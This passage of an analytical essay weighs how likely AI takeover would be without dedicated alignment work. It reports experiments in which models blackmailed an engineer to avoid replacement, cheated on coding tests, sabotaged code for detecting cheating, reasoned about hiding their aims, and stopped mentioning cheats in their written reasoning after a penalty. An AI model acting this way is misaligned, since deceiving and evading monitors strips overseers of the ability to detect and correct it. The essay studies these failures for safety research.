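Yudkowsky and Soares argue partly that most possible goals are bad for people, so whatever goal training produces will probably be bad too. MIRI compares the possible goals to lottery tickets, most of which lose. In Cotra's milder version of the argument, helpfulness is one of many goals that would produce the same behaviour in training. Joseph Carlsmith used another version in a report on scheming, where an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to gain power.

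Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning leads to a plainly false conclusion. They take the case of a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 worked examples. There are 10,000² = 100,000,000 possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. The number of functions that get all the examples right and do anything at all with the other pairs is therefore

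19,999^(100,000,000 − 992).

Almost all of these functions get nearly every new sum wrong. If training selected among them at random, networks would not learn to add, but they do. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced networks that were almost perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones. Such bad solutions can therefore be found, but ordinary training reliably avoids them even though many exist nearby.

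Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. The essay *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the problem with Bertrand's paradox, a geometry puzzle. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random straight line across a circle, from edge to edge, is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle that fits exactly inside. The answer is 1/3 if the two ends are random points on the edge, 1/2 if the line crosses a radius at right angles at a random point, and 1/4 if its midpoint is a random point inside the circle. "A random goal" is just as ambiguous until someone specifies how training selects goals.

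Defenders of the counting argument accept that a plain count is misleading, so they give simpler possibilities more weight. Many more settings of a network's parameters produce simple functions than complicated ones, so a count of settings predicts that networks will learn addition, a simple function. Defenders argue that unintended goals still outnumber the intended one when goals are weighted by simplicity. This is harder to check, because no one knows which goals are simple for a neural network.

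Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a better reply in the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay. A capable schemer gives the right answers in training whatever its goal, because that's the best way to reach a position where it can pursue the goal. Testing a network on new sums exposes it if it has only memorised its examples, but a schemer would pass such tests. Networks' success at learning addition is therefore weak evidence that they learn the intended goals. Byrnes accepts that his reply has little force for models too weak to scheme, and that the extra computation deception requires weakens the reply somewhat.

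Another commenter describes an experiment that partly supports both sides. Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right and ignored the coin when it was somewhere else. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training levels fixed this. So training can produce the wrong goal, but a little varied data can correct it if the developers know what to vary.

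Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming emerging by itself is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their criticism of the counting argument doesn't support a number that low, because it removes one reason to expect scheming without giving a reason to rule it out. They also briefly offer some direct evidence. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue. This evidence is suggestive, but it can't justify a probability as low as 0.1%.

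The dispute matters more for Yudkowsky and Soares's argument for takeover than for Cotra's. Their argument requires most of the goals that training could plausibly produce to be bad, so it is much weaker if counting possible goals is weak evidence. Cotra's claim that models will play the training game depends on which behaviour scores highest, and would still stand even if counting were worthless.

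### Whether models learn human norms from text

Critics also question the comparison with evolution. The post *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that training a model for a task is more like breeding animals than like natural selection. A dog breeder can watch for a trait such as gentleness, choose the dogs that have it, and change course if something goes wrong. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer an extended metaphor instead of a theory that could be tested against data.

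Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, gives a more detailed reply. Pretraining on human writing gives language models concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early. Evolution, by contrast, could not make early humans pursue genetic fitness directly, because they had no concept of it. A model can understand honesty without being honest, but Carlsmith thinks learning the concept so early makes the concept more likely to shape the model's later behaviour. He also notes that fairly simple training has produced good behaviour that carries over reasonably well to new situations.

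Carlsmith's other reply is to the claim that almost any goal would be fatal. He accepts that slightly wrong goals could be disastrous in an AI that reshapes the world to achieve them, but argues that developers don't need an AI they would trust with the whole future. They need one that follows instructions and refuses to seize power even when doing so would serve its other aims. Such an AI could have quite strange motives and still be safe, just as an image classifier can make odd mistakes and still be reliable enough to use.

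Carlsmith concedes that this might fail. An AI with any long-term aims could find a route to power that its rules don't quite forbid, and the rules might fail to constrain it the first time it has a real opportunity. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he is alarmed by the prospect of relying on AI with alien motives and superhuman ability. His reply also applies only partly to the baseline. Companies unconcerned about AI takeover would still train their models to follow instructions, because customers want that, but they would have much less reason to check that a model would turn down a chance at lasting power.

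Good behaviour in today's models is weak evidence about whether ordinary training leads to takeover. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI with a deep aim to help and an AI whose odd drives merely coincide with helpfulness would act alike in typical cases. They use unusual cases to tell the two apart, and find models' behaviour there worrying. Carlsmith answers that people who treat models' bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence should also count the good behaviour. That's fair for models of roughly today's ability. But even Shah takes little comfort from current models. His original worry was about AI whose reasoning people can't follow, and he doesn't think current systems have tested alignment methods on that problem.

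Shah is also optimistic because he expects many problems to show up early enough for researchers to work on them. This expectation supports a low estimate of the actual risk better than it supports a low baseline, because a strict baseline excludes much of that work.

### The steps that carry the estimate

The steps of the argument have very different support:

| Step | Evidence as of 2026 | Main objection |
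|---|---|---|
| The model becomes very capable and can make long plans | True by assumption | The training method may not scale that far |
| It understands how people train and score it | Crude examples exist | Few dispute it for advanced AI |
| It plays the training game | Models exploit flaws in scoring, but no one has shown a consistent strategy of this kind in very capable models | Training may favour honesty for other reasons |
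| It acquires aims that world control would serve | Plausible, with no direct demonstration | Short tasks teach short-term aims, and models may absorb human norms |
| Penalties teach it to wait | Plausible, and very hard to test safely | Penalties may change its aims instead |
| It succeeds in taking over | Follows if companies keep going until models could defeat humanity | Companies or governments may stop earlier |

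Most of the disagreement comes from the fourth step. Suppose Cotra's three assumptions hold and, to use invented numbers, the model has an 80% chance of playing the training game, a 70% chance of then acquiring aims that lead it to attempt a takeover, and a 90% chance of eventually succeeding if it tries. The risk is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 50%. Changing only the middle figure to 10% lowers the risk to about 7%.

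The first of those figures matters much less. Lowering it from 80% to 60% would reduce the 50% risk only to about 38%. Evidence that models cheat on their tests therefore isn't enough to determine the baseline. Someone who already expects cheating would learn more from seeing whether a model trained on short tasks pursues aims that outlast them.

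## What experiments show about models trained without alignment measures

Researchers can train two versions of a model, deliberately leaving a safety measure out of one and keeping everything else the same, although they can't rerun history to measure the baseline itself. Any difference in behaviour between the two versions shows the effect of removing the measure, which is what B − W requires. But these experiments measure how often a model misbehaves in a test, so a misbehaviour rate of 20% doesn't mean a 20% chance of catastrophe.

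The world an experiment approximates depends on how the version of the model without the measure being tested was trained. If that version has had only pretraining and rewards for solving coding tasks, it resembles a model from the world with no alignment training. If it has also been trained to refuse harmful requests in conversation, it is closer to the world with only ordinary safety work, which is the baseline. In many published comparisons, that version already has a great deal of safety training. These comparisons show what further work achieves from today's starting point, so they are only indirect evidence about B.

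### Cheating on code that spread to other behaviour

The main dispute about Cotra's argument is whether a model that learns to cheat on short tasks comes to pursue anything beyond its score. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic came close to testing this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a pretrained model documents or instructions describing ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training runs, choosing ones they knew a model could cheat on. In one cheat, the program quits early with a signal that the testing software reads as success, so every test appears to pass.

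The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected, and its scores on tests of quite different misbehaviour rose sharply at the same point in training. It also did two things that nothing in its training had rewarded. When asked about its goals, it reasoned about how to hide its real aims in about half of its responses. When asked to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

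MacDiarmid and colleagues then added standard safety training, using human feedback on ordinary chat prompts. The model began to behave well in conversation but still misbehaved as an agent. This version of the model is a fair approximation of the baseline, because any company selling a chatbot would train it to behave well in conversation. It may be too pessimistic for a company that mainly sells coding agents, because that company would also have commercial reasons to train how its models behave as agents.

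Some simple changes removed most of the effect. The wider misbehaviour did not appear when the researchers stopped the model from cheating, and safety training on a broader range of situations also worked. The easiest remedy was to state in the training instructions that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated almost every time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. Researchers call this inoculation prompting, and *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) counts it among the best current defences against this kind of spread.

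These remedies affect the baseline differently. A company would try to stop its models from cheating even if it had never heard of AI takeover, since customers don't want code that only appears to work. It would have much less reason to look for inoculation prompting, which leaves the cheating in place and removes a problem that few customers would notice. A world without alignment research can therefore lack a remedy even if it takes almost no effort to apply.

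The experiment shows that cheating can lead to other misbehaviour, but not how often this would happen in an ordinary training run, because the researchers supplied the cheats and chose tasks vulnerable to them. Supplying the cheats may matter less for newer models, which can learn about them from their pretraining text. The sabotage is the result most relevant to the takeover argument, because weakening a tool for detecting cheating did not raise the model's score on its task. But a model that sabotages one attempt in eight isn't clearly pursuing a stable aim, and nobody showed that it carried a plan from one session to the next.

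### Narrow training with broad effects

Jan Betley and colleagues had found a similar spread earlier in 2025 with a simpler method, described in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and didn't mention the security holes. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, chosen to reveal the effect, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. In some it said that AI should enslave humans, and in others it gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

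Two further versions of the model helped to isolate the cause. One was trained on secure code, and the other on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. Both stayed well behaved, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause the change. The change depended on the assistant giving insecure code to someone who hadn't asked for it.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that narrow fine-tuning damages a model's answers to some questions much more than others. They could partly predict which questions would be most affected from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. They also varied the learning schedule to see whether a model could learn the narrow task equally well while staying better aligned elsewhere, and found no strong example. Developers therefore probably can't avoid this damage just by training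 faster or slower.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation that fits these results. In pretraining, a language model learns to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this account, training a model to slip security holes into a stranger's code makes it more likely to play a character who would do that, and such characters tend to behave badly in other ways too. If the user has asked for insecure code, or the instructions permit cheating, the same output is only weak evidence of bad character, so much less bad behavior spreads to other situations.

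This explanation changes how much the results support the takeover argument. Cotra's model deceives people because deception raises its score, whereas a model playing a villain misbehaves because of stories in its training data, and may do so clumsily and for no gain. That makes the misbehavior easier to catch today, but a very capable model could still be dangerous, since a convincing simulation of a power-seeking character would seek power. The explanation also suggests that much of the danger depends on the text a model is trained on before reinforcement learning.

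### What models read about AI

Tice and colleagues tested the influence of this reading directly. They compared four language models of 6.9 billion parameters each, which is small by current standards. The models had the same design and nearly the same training, about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and their training text differed only in what it contained about AI. One model had ordinary web text. For another, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, along with villains such as the computer HAL 9000. The other two had ordinary web text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

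Tice and colleagues then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, such as accepting a shutdown or avoiding it, and told it that it was an AI assistant. They wrote some questions from articles and others from textbooks. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the article questions, and none covered the textbook questions, which therefore tested whether the effect carried over. Before any post-training, the models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

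| Text about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Since each question has only two answers, a model that picked at random would score 50%. The 45% score is close to that, so it could reflect no settled tendency rather than a mild preference for misbehaviour. The fall to 9% is easier to interpret, because random answers can't explain it. The improvement also carried over to the textbook questions, whereas the harm from the documents about misaligned AI did not.

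All four models then went through the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary web text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on extra documents about well-behaved AI. The 34% is the more useful baseline. The safety examples in this post-training came mostly from public collections about toxic content and dangerous requests, which a company would address for its customers anyway. Tice and colleagues point out that these examples don't address deception or power-seeking.

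After post-training, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI surprisingly behaved better than the one trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on a lot of bad behaviour may represent it more clearly, which makes it easier for later training to suppress. This makes it hard to predict how pretraining text would affect models if nobody had ever worked on alignment. The internet would have fewer papers about scheming AI but still plenty of science fiction, and nobody knows whether the change would make the finished models safer.

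The extra documents lowered scores on tests of general ability by an average of 2–4 percentage points, and adding them only in the last tenth of training produced most of their effect. A company could easily do this but might have no commercial reason to think of it. The results may not hold for larger systems, because Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, used only two-option questions, and did not include the reinforcement learning that companies now rely on for agents. Their method also failed to protect models against the kind of spread that Betley and colleagues discovered.

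In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found a related effect in later training. They trained models on documents discussing different specifications of how a model should behave, then gave them identical alignment training. The models could still end up with different values. A company that copied another's safety training examples might therefore get a different result.

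### Training that carries over to unfamiliar situations

A company that discovers bad behaviour will usually try to train it away. A company without alignment researchers would rely on such repairs, so the baseline depends heavily on whether they fix the underlying problem or only the cases the company happened to see. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) compares several repairs for a fault that Anthropic found in Claude 4. The model sometimes misbehaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer who was about to replace it.

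The researchers considered three possible causes: training might have rewarded the behaviour by accident, skills training might have generalised badly, or safety training might have left a gap. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without agentic tool use. In the unfamiliar setting, the model seems to have fallen back on expectations from its pretraining text about how an AI in a dramatic story behaves. In one of the scenarios, it behaved worse when the AI had a name other than Claude.

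Kutasov and colleagues measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved on three tests, covering blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant resisted temptation in similar dilemmas reduced the average misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with almost three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%.

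Training on 3 million tokens of a quite different kind of example worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. In the smaller set, the user rather than the AI faced an ethical dilemma, and the assistant gave careful advice. The quality of the advice mattered most. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

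The model trained on advice also did best on separate automated audits, where training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour even though it lowered the score on the test. Anthropic trained a released product, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on synthetic dilemmas, for example. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from those dilemmas it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

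This is bad news for a world with only ordinary safety work. A company embarrassed by reports of blackmail would naturally train its model against blackmail, see the rate fall, and announce that it had fixed the problem, when much of the underlying fault remained and was now harder to notice.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well, which together cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. To test whether such gains last, they took four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had been trained on the constitutional documents, and trained all four further with reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The three kept their advantage to the end, but this later training rewarded good behaviour, so it isn't a hard test of whether the gains last. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would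 stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating, as MacDiarmid and colleagues' model did.

### A mistaken penalty on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers read it to catch cheating. In October 2026 Google described an accident that made cheating harder to catch. In a small training run, separate from any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms associated with cheating became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of cheating in the solutions themselves became 26% more common. The share of cheats the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

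If the signs in the solutions are a fair count of cheats, these figures give rough estimates of how many the model didn't mention. For every 100 cheats at the start of training, there were 126 at the end. The number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty could not affect the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning cheating about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning cheating in the first run. The evidence that the penalty also increased cheating is weaker, since models often cheat more as training goes on, and the quoted comparison covers only what the model wrote.

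Google's training process accidentally lowered the score for writing about cheating, and the model wrote about it less. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A company that had never considered the problem might penalise such writing deliberately, because a model that never mentions cheating looks like a better product. The accident therefore supports a higher baseline risk mainly by showing how an ordinary attempt at quality control could hide evidence that people would need later.

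Written reasoning may become less useful even without such mistakes. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Good behaviour in current models

Researchers found the failures above by looking for them, and most interactions with current models go well. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, considers most current models "pretty well aligned", though he remains very worried about future ones (evhub 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*). Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of Kutasov and colleagues' work, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the company's test, whereas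 Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. According to Dragan and Popa, Gemini 4 Argon took none of the chances Google gave it to sabotage safety monitoring, though in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training.

Good behaviour can also spread. OpenAI rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios and found broad improvements on several alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, but got much weaker results on other models. They suspect that their synthetic data wasn't good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

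All these models had a great deal of alignment training, but their good behaviour still bears on the baseline because, if small efforts produce large improvements, a company might get much of the benefit from the modest efforts it would make anyway. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives the best support for this idea. AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods against ten known faults, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to break a model's rules. Each trial took about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The best methods substantially reduced all ten faults, carried over to new tests and larger models, and beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

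A company with such tools could fix many faults at almost no cost, and customers would notice several of these ten. But the agents worked to raise scores on public tests, so someone has to recognise a fault and build a test for it before agents can fix it this way. Anthropic adds that the study did not check whether the improvements would last through extended further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

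There are also signs that current models' good behaviour is shallower than it looks. Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of an interview with Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, describes a test in which users asked Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst. Claude gave lower estimates when users said they might invest in Anthropic, but not when they mentioned Google or OpenAI. Such a bias would be hard to spot in a single conversation. In *Doesn’t the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a model's apparent preferences vary so much with context that it hardly makes sense to ask what it wants.

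Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues, who work for the same company, found training that generalised well. Both can be true if most alignment training generalises poorly and the exceptions take careful research to find. That reading fits the evidence best, since even training on 10,000 examples of resisting temptation had so little effect until someone worked out what the examples were missing. It also implies that the gap between B and W could be large, because the methods that generalise best are the ones a company would be least likely to discover by patching visible faults.

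### Limits of the comparisons

None of these experiments involved a model that could take over. A weak model that blackmails a fictional engineer reveals its tendencies because it can't detect that people are watching, or because detecting this doesn't change its behavior. A much more capable model might have better tendencies and act on them reliably, or have worse ones and hide them, so results from weaker models can't establish how it would behave.

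Researchers also have no model free of the influence of safety work, which the baseline is supposed to exclude. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made chatbots commercially useful, came partly from people who were worried about alignment. Pretraining text now contains a lot of writing about AI safety and a lot of writing by well-behaved chatbots. The filtered model that Tice and colleagues trained avoids some of this influence, but the model is small, and its post-training included safety examples.

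Such an experiment can't show whether someone would have found the remedy for commercial reasons. If there was a 40% chance that a company building coding agents would have found an equivalent of inoculation prompting in time, alignment research deserves credit for only 60% of the difference the technique makes. Evidence about that chance has to come from how companies behave.

### How far to move an estimate

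Bayes' rule gives a way to adjust an estimate in light of such experiments. A person starts with odds that a hypothesis is true and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | true) / P(evidence | false).

Take the hypothesis that ordinary training tends to give very capable models aims that lead them to seek control. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a reader gives the hypothesis a 30% chance, and puts the baseline risk at 50% if it is true and 5% if it is false. The reader's overall baseline is then

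0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 5% = 18.5%.

The reader now learns that cheating on code led to sabotage, and that ordinary chat training didn't remove it. Suppose the reader gives this result a 90% chance of appearing if the hypothesis is true and a 60% chance if it is false. The second figure is high because the researchers chose vulnerable tasks and people tend to publish striking failures. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which raises the probability of the hypothesis from 30% to 39% and the baseline from 18.5% to 22.6%.

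Next, the reader considers how well small amounts of good training carried over to unfamiliar situations. If this result had a 50% chance of appearing when the hypothesis is true and an 80% chance when it is false, the hypothesis's probability falls to 29% and the baseline to 17.9%, slightly below where it began. The two striking sets of results barely changed the baseline because neither was very surprising, whether the hypothesis is true or false.

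Counting related studies separately can easily move the estimate too far. If the reader treated four studies of misbehaviour as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the probability of the hypothesis would rise from 30% to 68%, and the baseline would rise to 36%. But if models misbehave in all four because they slip into playing a bad character, the studies are largely evidence of the same fact, and the later ones should move the estimate much less than the first.

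In a more decisive experiment, researchers would train a capable model only on short tasks, without alignment measures, and look for an aim that it pursues across many sessions even when doing so lowers its score. Suppose they had a 50% chance of finding such an aim if the hypothesis is true and 5% if it is false. Finding one would raise the reader's original baseline from 18.5% to about 41%, and a thorough search that found nothing would lower it to about 13%.

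## How much safety companies and governments would supply anyway

Even if ordinary training gives capable models dangerous aims, companies and governments might notice the problem and fix it for reasons of their own. People who give low estimates of the baseline mostly expect this, unlike most people who give high ones. They disagree about how likely people are to notice a dangerous fault in time, and how likely they are then to fix the fault itself and not just its symptoms. As an invented example, someone who puts both probabilities at 95% expects about 10% of dangerous faults to survive (1 − 0.95 × 0.95). Someone who puts them at 60% and 40% expects 76% to survive.

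### Why companies might fix the problem for their own reasons

Companies have a commercial reason to make AI systems safe, because unreliable products sell badly. *The Role of Cooperation* (2019), a paper on competition between AI developers, treats safety as part of an AI system's value, since users need it to work as intended and resist misuse. A company whose coding agent deletes files will lose customers to one whose agent doesn't. Holden Karnofsky's *Success without dignity* suggests that companies might also pay testers to provoke bad behaviour in their models because they want strong guarantees against lawsuits, even if they never think about AI takeover.

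Rohin Shah gave AI Impacts several further reasons in 2019. Most importantly, he expected AI to improve gradually. A system twice as capable as a person would come before one three or four times as capable, and AI systems would fail in survivable ways before any could fail in a fatal one. Shah thought AI could hardly cause human extinction without deceiving people, and said he would be very surprised if no earlier system had been caught trying to deceive anyone. He also pointed out that the people who build AI would die in an extinction too.

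Shah cited fairness as a precedent for fixing a fault properly. Once people noticed that AI systems treated some groups worse than others, researchers worked extensively on the problem. Companies kept selling the systems in the meantime, which Shah thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. The precedent is therefore good evidence that researchers respond to a visible fault, but weak evidence that companies would stop using a system until the fault was fixed.

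Shah was right that failures would show up early. Researchers have since caught models lying to evaluators and sabotaging code. But many of those researchers worked on alignment and were looking for these failures, and the baseline excludes their work. Shah's rough 90% chance of avoiding extinction was for a milder scenario than the baseline, in which the safety field disappeared but its past work and many conscientious AI researchers remained.

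Gradual progress might also leave little time to fix faults. Shah still expects AI to improve smoothly as developers add computing power and labour, but he accepts that AI systems doing AI research could add so much labour that these improvements happen in a short time. Developers would then have only weeks to fix the kind of fault that took a year to understand in 2025.

### Why those fixes might fall short

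Customers mostly pay for good everyday behaviour. Shah says that before each launch Google checks, for example, whether a model will help someone write a suicide note or incite violence, and holds the model back if the results are bad enough. A company would want such checks anyway. It has much less commercial reason to look for a model that would seize power only if it had a real chance, because that model could satisfy every customer until then. This is why Cotra's "naive safety effort" can involve a lot of work and still miss the danger.

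A fix can also hide a fault without removing it. This happened when Anthropic trained Claude on dilemmas like those in its blackmail test, and when Google accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning in a small training run it described in October 2026. A company that judged success by complaints or test scores would have concluded that both had fixed the problem.

Even well-meaning companies have limited room for safety work. Shah describes a model like Gemini as one product that must meet perhaps a hundred constraints at once, from speed to the number of languages it supports. Improving one can unexpectedly damage another, so a company can make only a few safety improvements at a time. He advises outsiders to think of AI companies as apathetic rather than hostile. In a world with only ordinary safety work, companies would find it hard to make room for fixing a fault that no customer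 had noticed.

Developers' wish to survive protects people only if the developers believe their systems are dangerous. Suppose five companies each have a dangerous system, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe and releasing it. The chance of at least one release is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Sharing evidence would reduce independent mistakes, but it could also lead all the companies to make the same mistake.

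### A race between two teams

Rivalry can make a company cut precautions even when it understands the danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how, using a simple model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

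Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all the teams have chosen the same s. One team now considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the team gains εse/µ.
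- It already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, so the team loses ε/n.

Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

s = µ/(en),

or at s = 1 if that number is above 1. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team's expected value is then 0.25, although both would get 0.5 if they took full precautions. With five teams, the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

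The result also depends on what the teams know. For two teams with µ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | e = 1 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% | 39% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 42% | 10% |

In this model, the world is never safer when teams know more about capabilities than when they know nothing. When teams know everyone's capability, the leader takes more risks if its rival is close behind and fewer if it is far ahead. The 39% is more surprising, because teams with so little enmity have little reason to care who wins. But in that case a team that took full precautions would lose to a rival that took fewer, and the world's safety would then depend on the rival's precautions. A company makes a similar argument when it justifies its speed by saying that a less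 careful competitor would otherwise get there first.

AI companies today use one another's products and publish test results, so the bottom row probably fits them best, although they keep their newest models private for a time.

### Whether caution can be the equilibrium

Shah rejected this picture of a race. He told AI Impacts that being ahead would shift the balance of power only gradually, so there would be no point at which a developer could say it had won. A company that hurried would gain a little power but raise the risk of its own destruction, which he thought was a bad trade. Nuclear weapons were different, since the first country to have them could use them without destroying itself. He therefore saw caution as an equilibrium, meaning that no company gains by abandoning it while the others stay careful. He would worry more if a small lead could bring lasting control, or if some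 developers didn't believe in the danger.

In the model's terms, Shah thinks that e is low, or that cutting precautions gains a company little. That removes the danger in some versions of the race but not all, as the 39% shows. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) relaxes the assumption that teams choose their safety level only once. It lets two firms change speed at any time while safety knowledge improves at a fixed, slower rate. Whenever the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If that risk is low, the firms always race. If it is high, they can sustain a safe pace and racing is no longer an equilibrium. In between, either pattern can persist.

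The risk of disaster may have to be very high before profit alone makes firms slow down. Suppose two firms' profits grow by 20% a year if they race and by 10% if they keep pace with safety knowledge. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if racing brings a constant risk of disaster, the slower pace is worth more to the firms only when that risk exceeds about 10% a year. The firms in the model lose only profits in a disaster. If they also cared about other people's losses, or about their own lives, as Shah expects, they would slow down at a lower level of risk.

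*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a simpler game with the same three ranges. If two players both develop AI safely, each expects 59 points. If one switches to unsafe development, it expects 121.6 points when no disaster happens, and the safe player expects 5.4. If p is the chance that unsafe development ends in disaster, mutual safety is stable only when 59 ≥ (1 − p) × 121.6, so p must be at least about 52%. If both develop unsafely, each expects 68 points without a disaster, so neither gains by switching to safety alone unless p exceeds about 92%. A disaster in this game ruins only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI takeover would ruin everyone, so a careful company would gain even less from its own caution while its rival stayed reckless.

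Several assumptions therefore decide whether Shah or Armstrong and colleagues are closer to the truth:

| Question | Caution is likelier if | Racing is likelier if |
|---|---|---|
| What does being first bring? | A modest, temporary advantage | Lasting control, or most of the profits |
| How dangerous do developers think haste is? | All of them think it very dangerous | At least one thinks the danger is small |
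| How much time do precautions cost? | Little | A great deal |
| Can rivals see a company speed up? | Yes, and they can respond quickly | No, because it hides its newest models |
| How much do developers value the distant future? | A lot | Little |

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes three reasons for companies to go too fast: they are competing for a large prize, they give less weight to the future, and the risks each company takes fall partly on others. Shah's point that there is no finish line addresses only the first.

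Companies can also race when it isn't in their interest. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish developer, and that treating a situation as a race doesn't show that it is one. This gives companies a good reason to reconsider, but a baseline estimate has to predict what they will do, including whether they will race by mistake, which is as dangerous as racing for good reasons.

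By 2026 the leaders of AI companies were publicly worried about going too fast. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back international work on the tools needed to slow development. The leaders' concern fits Shah's expectation that developers would fear for themselves. They called for coordination instead of simply slowing down, which suggests that none of them thought their company could safely slow down alone.

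### Karnofsky's argument that luck could be enough

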